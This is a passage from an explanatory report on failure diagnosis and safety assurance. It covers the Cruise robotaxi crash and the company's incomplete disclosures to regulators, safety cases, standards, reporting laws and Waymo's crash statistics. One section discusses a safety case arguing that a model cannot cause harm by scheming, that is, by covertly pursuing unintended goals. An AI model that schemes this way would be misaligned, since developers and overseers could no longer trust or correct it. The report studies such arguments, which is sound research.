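| 1.78 | It stops for less than a tenth of a second | 0 |
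| 1.83 | It moves off with her underneath | Peaks at 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | The software detects a mismatch between the wheels and orders an immediate stop | Not stated |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest about 20 feet further on | 0 |

The robotaxi had been tracking the woman for about 35 seconds when the Nissan hit her. The paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the planning software checked only whether either would get in the robotaxi's way.

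Exponent's own figures suggest that the robotaxi should have had time to avoid her if it had braked promptly when the Nissan hit her, although Exponent concludes that it might not have been able to. By those figures, the robotaxi could have stopped in time if it had called for braking at least 0.78 seconds before hitting her. The Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before that deadline, when the robotaxi was still about 23 metres away, judging by its speed.

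Exponent has better support for its conclusion that a human driver probably couldn't have avoided her. It estimates that people take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, so only the quickest drivers, if any, would have braked in time.

### Why the car moved again

The dragging began with a tracking error. After the Nissan hit the woman, the robotaxi recognised her only intermittently. Just before contact, its lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only her raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore had the wrong position for her.

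The collision-detection software relied on that position and classified a frontal impact as a side impact. It therefore chose an "outermost lane stop", which meant pulling over to the edge of the road, instead of the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the wrong label for the lane edge, so the software did not register that the car had reached a suitable place to stop, and the car drove on.

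Exponent identifies the wrong impact classification as the root cause of the dragging, and the tracking and map errors as contributing factors. It rules out the car's failure to classify her as a person as a cause, because after a collision the software treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as if it were a pedestrian. A better estimate of her position, however, would have changed the car's response.

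The map error shows why a diagnosis has to explain a failure as well as locate it. A correct map would probably have kept the car stopped on this street, but a car with a correct map could still drag someone it hit in an inner lane. Correcting the impact classification would address both cases. But Who&When attributes a failure to the earliest decisive error, which might be the map error here because the map was already wrong when the car set out.

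The car made its final stop because its left rear wheel was turning differently from the others, and the software treated this as a malfunction. According to Quinn Emanuel's report, the car could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet or a full block in search of a place to pull over. This stop, too, had little to do with recognising a person.

Notes from the morning after the crash show that Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, planned to tell NHTSA that remote assistance had characterised the crash as a minor collision, which permitted a pullover. On 16 October, however, Cruise told California officials that remote assistance had contributed only after the car's final stop. An investigator who accepted the first explanation might have looked for the error in the remote assistance centre in Arizona instead of in the car.

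### What Cruise knew and what it showed

Wood realised from the car's data that it had probably moved with the woman underneath, and he posted this in an internal chat at 3:45 a.m. on 3 October. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting where staff discussed the movement. By 6:28 a.m., staff also had a link to a video showing the movement, and Cruise had several recordings of the crash.

| Recording | What it shows | Who received or saw it |
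|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds, one camera | The Nissan hitting the woman | No regulator, as far as Quinn Emanuel could establish |
| 14 seconds | The Nissan's impact and the robotaxi's collision, but not the dragging | Police, on the night |
| 21 seconds | A slowed-down version that ends at about the robotaxi's impact | Journalists, by screen-sharing |
| 45 seconds, nine cameras | The whole sequence, including the dragging | NHTSA on 3 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) on 13 October, the CPUC on 19 October |

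The shorter recordings were genuine, and they showed the Nissan that early news reports had left out. They also made the robotaxi's behavior look reassuring, because they ended before it dragged the woman, which was the most damaging thing it did. Cruise's press team told reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting" her, but that stop lasted less than a tenth of a second. The press team wrote this statement before it knew about the dragging, but kept using it into the afternoon, after senior leaders had discussed the dragging.

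Cruise planned to play the 45-second video at its 3 October meetings with officials and answer questions, without pointing out the dragging. At the NHTSA meeting, Wood's internet connection kept failing. At least two attendees said he also paused the video after the first impact to take questions and never restarted it.

Accounts differ on how much of the video the DMV saw. In its suspension order, California DMV (2023) states that the footage ended when the car first stopped. Most Cruise staff who remembered the meeting said Wood played the full video, though one agreed with the DMV. A forensic examination of his computer didn't settle the question. Quinn Emanuel concluded that he had probably played or tried to play all of it, but that connection problems had probably kept officials from seeing the dragging. One piece of evidence for this conclusion came on 13 October, when Cruise showed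 the DMV a different video. An official reportedly said it was not the one they had seen and asked for the nine-camera view.

When Cruise met San Francisco's transport agency, police and fire department on the afternoon of 3 October, the full video played without interruption. Officials watched it as many as six times and asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it. Two Cruise employees who had never seen the video before also noticed the movement. The dragging was therefore clear to people who watched the whole recording, which makes Cruise's failure to check what the other agencies had seen more serious.

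The written reports that Cruise filed one day and ten days after the crash also left out the dragging, although NHTSA asks on its form for details from before, during and after a crash. A paralegal who said he didn't know about the dragging wrote the first report. Cruise added the dragging on 3 November, after pressure from GM.

### The suspension and the recall

On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for its public service. It gave two grounds in its order on the testing permit. The first was that the pullover increased the risk of further injury and suggested that Cruise's cars might not respond safely after hitting a pedestrian. The crash car was operating under the public-service permit, but the DMV reasoned that the test cars might behave the same way.

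The second ground is that Cruise failed to disclose the pullover at the meeting on 3 October, which made it harder for the department to evaluate the cars' safety. This argument doesn't depend on which video Wood played, because Cruise accepts that nobody described the dragging. The Drive quotes a statement containing the stronger charge that the company had "misrepresented" safety information. The suspension had no set end date, according to California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver, but to regain its driverless permits it had to provide a root-cause analysis and explain why it had not shared complete data at first.

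The dispute mattered because a regulator with the full account on the first day could have judged for itself whether Cruise was right to keep its fleet running. On 3 October, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick software fix. Chief executive Kyle Vogt and chief operating officer Gil West decided against it, citing the cars' overall safety record, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an extremely rare "edge case". The cars kept operating without drivers for three more weeks.

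Cruise paused its driverless service nationwide within days of the suspension and filed a recall of 950 driving systems on 2 November. The recall described the defect as causing a car to pull over when it should have stayed still. Cruise said its new software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October and promised to install it before driverless service resumed. Cruise offered no record of driverless operation with the new software, so the evidence that it worked came from the company's own analysis.

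### Did Cruise mislead officials deliberately?

Cruise said its staff expected the video to "speak for itself" and were preoccupied with showing that the Nissan had caused the crash. Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence it had reviewed did not establish an intention to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude. The firm's strongest argument is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the day after the crash and showed it to city officials, which would make little sense if the company was trying to hide the dragging from the DMV.

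Other evidence in the report is less favourable. Before the NHTSA meeting, a company lawyer described the car's movement as the "biggest issue", yet according to a prepared answer, Cruise had found no fault in the car's response. After the DMV meeting, an employee who attended was reportedly relieved that officials hadn't noticed the dragging. This suggests that some staff knew officials might have missed an important fact and didn't tell them, though it doesn't prove that anyone planned to deceive the DMV.

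Cruise's handling of the press was more clearly deliberate. Senior leaders decided not to correct the original statement, and one employee wrote that they were leaning towards sharing nothing more unless the company was "backed into a corner". Lawyers hired by Cruise and GM made the finding about intent, and they did not interview the regulators.

A later federal case went further than Quinn Emanuel. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine and would avoid prosecution if it met the agreement's terms. The admission concerned the report to NHTSA, so it doesn't settle what staff intended at the DMV meeting, but it makes it much harder to believe that the written omission was innocent.

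### Penalties, new reports and access to the evidence

NHTSA had already imposed a separate $1.5 million penalty over the one-day and ten-day reports. Under NHTSA's *Consent Order*, signed in September 2024, Cruise had to submit a plan to improve its crash reporting and, for at least two years, report every 90 days on its operations, software updates, traffic violations and safety measures. Cruise reviewed its older crash reports and added details to four of them. The CPUC had also accused Cruise of withholding information, and the company offered to pay $75,000 and give the commission more data on collisions and the stops that follow them.

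By then, Vogt had resigned, and Cruise had dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before driverless service had resumed, so there was little opportunity to see whether the new reporting duties worked. NHTSA has since revised its general crash-reporting rules.

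More detailed reports would help, but they would still be a company's account of its own crash. Even Exponent depended on Cruise for its data and could not guarantee that the material was complete. It had far better access than the public, since it inspected the car, interviewed engineers and examined the recorded data frame by frame. The published version of its report leaves out two subsections on the collision and the car's response, including their headings. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) describes the analysis as heavily redacted and says Exponent is known for working with defendants. These are good reasons to let investigators whom Cruise did not hire examine the same data, though they do not show that Exponent's findings are wrong.

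Companies have legitimate reasons to keep parts of a crash record private, such as protecting the injured person and the company's trade secrets, but they could give a regulator the complete record in confidence. On 10 October, the DMV asked for nine camera views from 60 seconds before the collision until police told remote assistance to disable the car. Cruise first showed the DMV a nine-minute video with six views, which left out the low front cameras that showed the impact and pullover most clearly. The 2024 consent order still doesn't require any of Cruise's regular reports to include the original recording of a crash.

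## Safety cases, standards and laws: where diagnosis enters assurance

Cruise said that its new software would have kept the car still, and the evidence for this came from the company itself. Assurance is the work of justifying confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers usually present claims like Cruise's in a safety case, a structured argument for the system's safety, backed by evidence, so that other people can check them. After an accident, part of the argument often depends on a diagnosis.

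### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three basic parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the robot stops when its load is too heavy". Evidence is a test result, a log or anything else that establishes a fact. An argument is the reasoning that connects evidence to a claim, or several smaller claims to a larger one. Together they form a tree, with one top claim at the root and evidence at the leaves.

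The tree can be very large. The case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, *LLMs as Judges*, 2025).

A defeater is a reason to doubt part of a safety case. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone whose makers claim it can fly safely in the current wind. Unexpected turbulence higher up is a possible defeater. A rebutting defeater is an argument that a claim is false, while an undercutting defeater weakens the link between the claim and its evidence. A video of a gripper dropping a box rebuts the claim that the gripper holds every box. If engineers tested the gripper only on empty boxes, that would undercut the claim without showing that it is false.

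### A safety case for the dropped box

Suppose the warehouse operator blames the dropped box on the wrong weight estimate. The operator fits a scale to the shelf, makes the planner use its readings, and presents these changes as the case for putting the robots back to work.

| | Claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The operator has removed the cause of the dropped box | Claims A, B and C |
| A | The low weight estimate alone caused the drop | The log, which shows an estimate of 4 kg and a force reading of about 9 kg |
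| B | The planner now receives the correct weight | 500 boxes weighed on the new scale, all correct to within 0.2 kg |
| C | With the correct weight, the robots carry small, dense boxes without dropping them | 100 carries over the floor joint with no drops |

If the attribution is wrong and worn gripper pads caused the drop, Claim A is false. Claim B is still true, but an accurate scale doesn't prevent drops caused by worn pads. Claim C may also be true, because the planner now sends two robots to carry a 9 kg box. But the top claim is false, and the next box to fall could be a 5 kg one that Robot A carries alone. The operator has 600 good test results supporting B and C, but only one log supporting A.

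The safety case can fail even if the operator has correctly identified the decisive error. If the low estimate and the worn pads together made the box fall, correcting the estimate would have prevented the fall, so the estimate meets the Who&When definition of a decisive error. But claim A is that the estimate alone was to blame, and the pads are still worn. A safety case therefore needs a list of everything that contributed, while most attribution methods return only one cause.

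A reviewer could raise these defeaters.

| Defeater | Effect | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| With new pads, the same light grip holds a 9 kg box | Rebuts A | Repeat the carry with new pads |
| The force reading was wrong and the box weighed 4 kg | Rebuts A | Weigh the crushed box and its contents |
| The robots' clocks disagree | Undercuts any argument from the order of events | Compare the clocks |
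| The robot in the 100 test carries had new pads | Undercuts C | Repeat the carries with worn pads |

All four tests are cheap compared with another accident, and two of them need no moving robot.

The case also can't support its top claim more strongly than it supports claim A. Good attribution methods identify the right step in about half of the shorter Who&When logs. If the operator had accepted claim A only because such a method produced it, the top claim would warrant at most about 50% confidence, however many boxes the operator weighed. The figure for a warehouse could well be lower, since the Who&When logs come from software agents.

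The operator could avoid this dependence by arguing for a different top claim, such as "a falling box will not injure anyone". A fence that keeps people away from the robots would support that claim whichever component failed. So not every safety claim depends on diagnosis. But boxes would still break, the fence would take up space, and the operator still wouldn't know whether other sites with the same robots had the same problem.

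### What the standards ask about causes

Standards for road vehicles divide causes mainly by whether something malfunctioned.

| Standard | Edition | Causes it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2018 | Malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, from broken hardware to design faults |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Functions that work as built but are not good enough, and foreseeable misuse |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | Errors and inadequate outputs of AI components in road vehicles |
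| UL 4600 | 2023 | Any cause that could undermine the safety case for an autonomous product |
| ISO 10218 | 2025 | Hazards of industrial robots and of the workplaces around them |

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often people are exposed to it and how well they could control it. The rating determines how rigorous their work must be. Engineers then reason backwards from the hazard to the faults that could produce it, and forwards from each fault to its effects. Car B's weak brakes at the merge are a typical fault for this standard to cover.

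ISO 21448 covers harm without a malfunction. It describes the cause as an insufficiency in the system together with a triggering condition that exposes it. In the Cruise crash, the lidar's limited view of the woman was the triggering condition, and the tracking software's inability to handle it was the insufficiency. Under the standard, engineers should search for such conditions, including ones nobody has yet encountered.

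ISO/PAS 8800 extends both approaches to AI components and adds requirements for training data and for an assurance argument. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement to publish than a full ISO standard.

UL 4600 requires a safety case and calls for the developer to keep comparing it with experience on the road. Developers do this with safety performance indicators. Each measures something against a threshold and is tied to a claim in the safety case. The warehouse operator could similarly count loads that turn out at least 1 kg heavier than planned. A rise in that count would cast doubt on claim B before any box fell.

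ISO 10218 has one part for the robot and another for the finished installation. It requires the company that installs the robots to assess the risks of the whole workplace and to make protective functions, such as an emergency stop, reliable enough for those risks. These functions limit the harm a bad plan can do. The warehouse robots' driving would probably fall under ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless industrial trucks.

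### Where an LLM planning error fits

The warehouse planner received a weight estimate of 4 kg, so it assigned Robot A to carry the box alone. ISO 21448 fits this failure better than ISO 26262's idea of a malfunction, because no hardware fault contributed to the decision and the planner behaved as its designers intended. In ISO 21448's terms, the insufficiency is that the vision-language model estimates weight from size, and the triggering condition is a small, dense box. In ISO/PAS 8800's terms, the estimate is an inadequate output of an AI component. ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 apply only to road vehicles, so a warehouse could use them as guidance but could not claim compliance.

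The fit is worse when the LLM makes the mistake. Engineers look for triggering conditions by testing, but an LLM may plan correctly for the same box 19 times and incorrectly the twentieth. Lee and colleagues point out that traditional safety cases assume the same input produces the same output.

The trigger may also be a message from another agent, like the false announcements that stopped whole teams in the simulated households. Engineers can't list every message one agent might send another, as they can, fairly completely, for types of box, road surface and weather.

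It can also be unclear whether the specification or the model is at fault. For example, CoLMDriver's prompt defines SLOWER ambiguously. If the critic halts a car that had only offered to slow down, one engineer could blame the prompt and rewrite it, while another could blame the model for misinterpreting the prompt and replace the model.

Finally, the model may change after the operator has finished the safety case. Lee and colleagues note that many AI applications depend on models that another company maintains and may update without notice. After such an update, the 100 test carries would be evidence about a version of the planner that is no longer in use.

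A real failure can also have causes that fall under different standards. The warehouse drop may involve a worn part, a poor estimate and a slow message. Specialists who each looked only for the causes covered by their own standard could all write correct reports and still miss how those causes combined.

### What the law requires companies to record and report

The table covers the main duties in the European Union (EU), in UN vehicle regulations and in the United States.

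| Rule | Duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk AI systems must log events automatically throughout their lifetime | Starts on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I |
| EU AI Act, Article 19 | Providers must keep the logs for at least six months | Same dates |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers must report serious incidents | Applies from 2 August 2026, but only to high-risk systems |
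| EU Machinery Regulation, Annex III, section 1.2.1 | Certain machines must store data on safety-related decisions for one year and a record of safety software versions for five | Starts on 20 January 2027 |
| UN Regulation 157, paragraph 8 | Cars with automated lane keeping must log events such as activation, requests for the driver to take over, emergency manoeuvres and collisions | In force since 2021 |
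| UN Regulation 160 | Cars must record data such as speed and braking in the seconds before a crash | In force since 2021 |
| UN regulation on automated driving systems | Manufacturers would need a safety case, a data recorder and a system for reporting problems in service | A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026 for a vote in June; a regulation adopted then would take effect around January 2027 |
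| US Standing General Order 2021-01 | Companies must report crashes involving automated driving, the serious ones within five days | Third amended version took effect on 16 June 2025 |

The later dates for the AI Act come from the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 and whose official text is on EUR-Lex. It postponed the logging duty and the rules that define a high-risk system, but not Article 73, which requires incidents to be reported. The reporting duty therefore began before any system officially counted as high-risk, and it will have little practical effect until the definitions apply.

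Article 73 is the part of the AI Act that depends most on diagnosis. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It can't wait for a complete diagnosis, because the report is due within 15 days of its learning of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for the most widespread cases. It may send an incomplete report first, but must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action.

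The provider must also tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. For an LLM team, such changes could include clearing an agent's memory, rewriting a prompt or switching to a new model. But the rule protects the evidence only until the provider gives notice, and it doesn't require the provider to keep a working copy of the old system.

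Few of the systems described so far would come directly under these articles. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, which already covered cars. Articles 12 and 73 don't apply to products in that section. The walking-therapy robot would be the main exception. If a company sold it as a medical device, the robot would need to keep logs under Article 12 from August 2028, but the company would report most incidents under medical-device law.

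For machinery, the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) warns that their effect will depend on what the Commission writes. A supplier might argue that its planning agent is not a safety component because it only makes the warehouse more efficient, and Article 6(1a) excludes AI used solely for such purposes. Article 6(1b) closes most of this gap by including any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

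The Commission's instructions leave out Article 25(4), which would help an investigator by requiring a company that supplies an AI model for a high-risk system to agree in writing what information and technical access it will provide. The articles that the new machinery rules must reflect include Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73 but not Article 25. A warehouse-robot manufacturer may therefore have to log its system's decisions without a matching right to information from the company that supplies the LLM.

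The US order is narrower in subject but already produces public data. It applies to companies that NHTSA has named and covers crashes in which automated driving was active within 30 seconds of impact. Serious crashes include those that kill someone, send someone to hospital or involve a pedestrian. The earlier version, under which Cruise filed its incomplete reports, required the first report within one day. The current five-day deadline gives companies more time to learn what happened, but the regulator learns of a possible danger later.

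### What these records leave out

An investigator of an LLM team would want the prompts (everything each model received before it answered), the messages between agents with the times they were sent and received, and the contents of each agent's memory. To repeat a decision, they would need the exact model version and its sampling settings, which control the randomness of its output.

| Record needed | AI Act, Article 12 | Machinery Regulation | UN Regulation 157 | US crash report |
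|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Not specified | Possibly, as data on a safety-related decision | No | No |
| Messages between agents | Not specified | Possibly | No | No |
| Model version | Not specified | Only if the model counts as safety software | Version of the driving software | Version of the driving system |
| Sampling settings | Not specified | Not specified | No | No |
| Memory contents | Not specified | Possibly | No | No |

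Article 12 of the AI Act requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system after sale, but it lists required entries only for certain biometric systems (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). aai-institute's *Record-keeping* advises providers to base what they record on their risk assessment and the system's intended purpose. A careful provider could conclude that it must keep every prompt, while another might log only when each task began and ended.

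The Machinery Regulation comes closest to requiring a log of an agent's decisions. But its one-year rule applies to machines with "self-evolving" behaviour, and it is debatable whether that includes an LLM that stops learning before the manufacturer installs it. The data also serve only to show an authority, on request, that the machine complies, so this provision gives an injured worker or a rival investigator no right to them.

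UN recorders were designed to show whether the driver or the system was in control. In the invented merge example, they would show the collision and how hard Car B braked, but not that Car A's message arrived late, so an investigator would probably blame the brakes alone.

These gaps would make diagnosis considerably worse. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* found that failure attribution was much less accurate with only the agents' outputs, and most legally required recorders would not store even those.

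Access and privacy are bigger obstacles to keeping a full record than storage. An agent that reads 10,000 tokens of text every five seconds, at about four bytes per token, would produce 29 megabytes an hour, which is less than a minute of ordinary high-definition video. But the LLM's supplier may keep its instructions to the model secret and may not identify every update, and a robot's memory may contain conversations with workers or patients. A manufacturer could seal the full record when an accident happens and open it only to investigators, but it would have to arrange this with its suppliers beforehand.

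### Can a safety case justify a decision already made?

The people who write a safety case usually work for the company that wants to use the system, so they may look for support for a conclusion they have already reached. This happened with a British military Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the main dangers. The people who produced it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the case as paperwork.

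The same worry applies to the first safety cases for AI models. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The company argued that the model would need both stealth and awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm this way, and that it lacked enough of at least one.

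One reply to the objection is to have outsiders challenge the safety case, as Barrett, Bloomfield and four colleagues did in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They began by trying to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the authors' bias toward showing it was safe. They also wrote structured arguments against the safety case, called counter-cases. The work took about four person-months.

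The reviewers found a weakness in one of DeepMind's central claims, that an AI system would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm because people under normal oversight can't cause it. In 2024, a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers, and nobody involved was hiding anything. This is a good rebutting defeater because it shows that one accepted change can cause severe harm.

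The review is weaker evidence that outside criticism changes decisions. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and could not tell whether the company had used the safety case in deciding to deploy the model. They also could not see any unpublished hazard analysis, so some of the gaps they found may exist only in the published version.

Another reply is to test whether the person who makes the decision understands the system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, argue that a finished safety case no longer proves that anyone does, because companies work under time pressure and AI can write convincing documents. They propose that decision-makers show they can explain the case, reason with it, predict what would happen in new situations, challenge it and revise it. The warehouse manager,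 for instance, might have to predict what would happen if a robot with worn pads picked up a 5 kg box.

They worked through the method for a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its robots. They designed tests of understanding but did not try them on decision-makers, so nobody knows whether the tests would expose someone who had made up their mind beforehand. A manager could also fully understand a diagnosis that is wrong. The exercise did expose a practical problem, since AI developers don't generally provide safety cases for their models that a robot manufacturer could build into its own.

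Gohar and colleagues try to make criticism harder to ignore by recording each defeater on a standard card. From 46 papers and their own experience, they derived 16 things to document, including who raised the doubt, which component and software version it concerns, why the company accepted or rejected it, what risk remains and what should cause a new review. The worn-pad defeater would then stay on file even if the operator dismissed it, and another drop would prompt a new review. A company could still fill its files with trivial, easily answered doubts. The researchers demonstrated the cards on two systems but did not test whether reviewers who use them find more problems.

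LLMs could make reviews cheaper, but Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues found that the four models they tested sometimes invented problems or made comments too general to be useful. They concluded that human reviewers were still necessary. Newer models may well be better at checking whether an argument is coherent. But checking the dropped-box case also requires someone to look at the gripper pads, which no reviewer can do from the documents.

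A company can also limit its room for excuses by making commitments in advance. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that a safety case explain what observed behaviour would make it invalid. Before fitting the scale, the warehouse operator could write down that if the robots drop even one correctly weighed box, claim A is false and it will take them out of service. If such a box then fell, the operator would have to abandon the diagnosis or openly break the commitment.

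## Waymo's crash record: whether good outcomes can replace diagnosis

A deployer who can't be sure of a diagnosis could rely on results instead. If robotaxis injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do, it may not matter much that nobody can explain every remaining crash. Waymo is the best test of this idea because, unlike most of its competitors, it publishes its mileage in detail.

### The case for relying on results

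People trust some drugs and drivers because of their results. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades because trials showed that it helps, though they don't fully understand how it works. A driving examiner passes a learner after watching them drive well, without knowing how the learner's brain recognises a cyclist.

A crash record also includes harm from every cause, even causes nobody has thought of. Attribution methods still identify the wrong step in most long logs, so an operator who insisted on diagnosis might give up strong evidence for weak evidence. Delaying deployment can also cause harm. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation model in which deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Smart Cities Dive reports that Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, wants regulators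 and the public to judge these cars by "consistent data collected over millions of miles" rather than by isolated incidents.

The comparisons with medicines and drivers have limits. A robotaxi's software changes over time, while the drug in a tablet stays the same. An examiner can learn a lot from a short driving test because learners have familiar human abilities and weaknesses. If a driver blacks out at the wheel, doctors usually look for the reason before the person drives again. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes another objection, that a company testing a cancer drug can't escape the rules for trials by arguing that the patients would have died of cancer anyway.

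### 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas. It leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
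|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |

The intervals are based on the crash counts that the published reductions imply. For serious injuries, the published reduction implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The intervals allow for chance in Waymo's count but not for errors in the benchmark, which are harder to estimate.

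The method comes from two peer-reviewed studies. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. A follow-up, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles. The largest reduction was at intersections, where Waymo vehicles had 96% fewer injury-causing collisions with other vehicles (interval 87–99%).

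The breakdown by type also shows where problems remain. Rear-end collisions made up 88 of Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes to June 2026, and the reduction for that type was only 48%. The count doesn't explain why, but other drivers may be running into Waymo's cars.

### Is the human benchmark fair?

The most useful outside check is *Rise of the machines*, a preprint by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They read the crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They counted 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars that met this test over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower (interval 60–75%) than the 4.06 for human drivers. In 13 of the 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes, the other car hit the Waymo.

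The size of the advantage depends heavily on the benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, but Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Waymo's benchmark concentrates on busy districts and includes an estimate of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and did not adjust for unreported crashes. Waymo's injury reduction there is 90% by its own figures and about 76% by theirs. For all reportable crashes in San Francisco, they found a reduction of only 35%.

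The correction for unreported crashes is not what produces Waymo's overall result. Without it, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

Critics also say that average human drivers set a low standard, since some are drunk or looking at a phone. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) makes this point in its title, and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating the average doesn't make a car "safe". Waymo replies that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. But if such drivers had half the average rate of serious crashes, they would have had 29 over Waymo's mileage, and Waymo's 3 crashes would still be 90% fewer.

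Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer insurance claims for injuries than drivers of recent car models, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Waymo took part in that study. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, so it doesn't need mileage data, and its findings are consistent with the others.

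Finally, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' sample had nobody inside who could be hurt. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer, so there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have crashed less than average human drivers on these streets.

### How much a clean record proves

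Suppose a failure has probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials. The probability of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

RAND applied this to deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans died on the roads at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need

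$$\frac{3}{1.09/10^8} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death to show that it was no worse.

Waymo's cars have driven almost that distance, but they have been involved in a fatal crash. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him, according to tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. One death raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7 and the required distance to about 435 million miles, even if Waymo's software was not at fault. Waymo says it has too few miles to draw conclusions about deaths.

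Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles they studied. By the same rule, the true rate could still have been 0.06 per million miles, nearly three times the human rate in their data.

More driving will reduce this uncertainty. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman estimated that Waymo might need 20 years without a death, but he wrote that when it gave about 50,000 rides a week. Its cars now drive about four million miles a week and at that rate could cover 275 million miles in 16 months. CleanTechnica's *Why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles* (2025) argues that proof across many environments would take far longer.

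The same rule can test a repair. If a fault appeared once in 500 encounters, an unrepaired system would complete 1,500 encounters without a failure only 5% of the time. A clean run that long would be good evidence that the fault had become rarer, but weaker evidence that it was gone, because a repair that only halved the rate would pass the same test 22% of the time. If the fault recurred once, the operator would need about 2,400 encounters in total for equally good evidence that it had become rarer.

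The encounters must also resemble those in which the fault appeared. If a car misses a stop arm only in low sun, stopping correctly for 1,500 buses at midday doesn't show that the fault is fixed. To do this calculation for Waymo's school-bus repair, anyone outside the company would need the number of encounters that NHTSA requested.

### What each kind of evidence misses

A crash record leaves out dangerous behaviour that does not cause a crash. Waymo reported no collisions from its school-bus fault, so those incidents do not appear in its crash statistics. The company stopped using motorways in May 2026 because of problems in construction zones, but tucson.com found no construction-related motorway crashes involving Waymo in the federal data for Phoenix.

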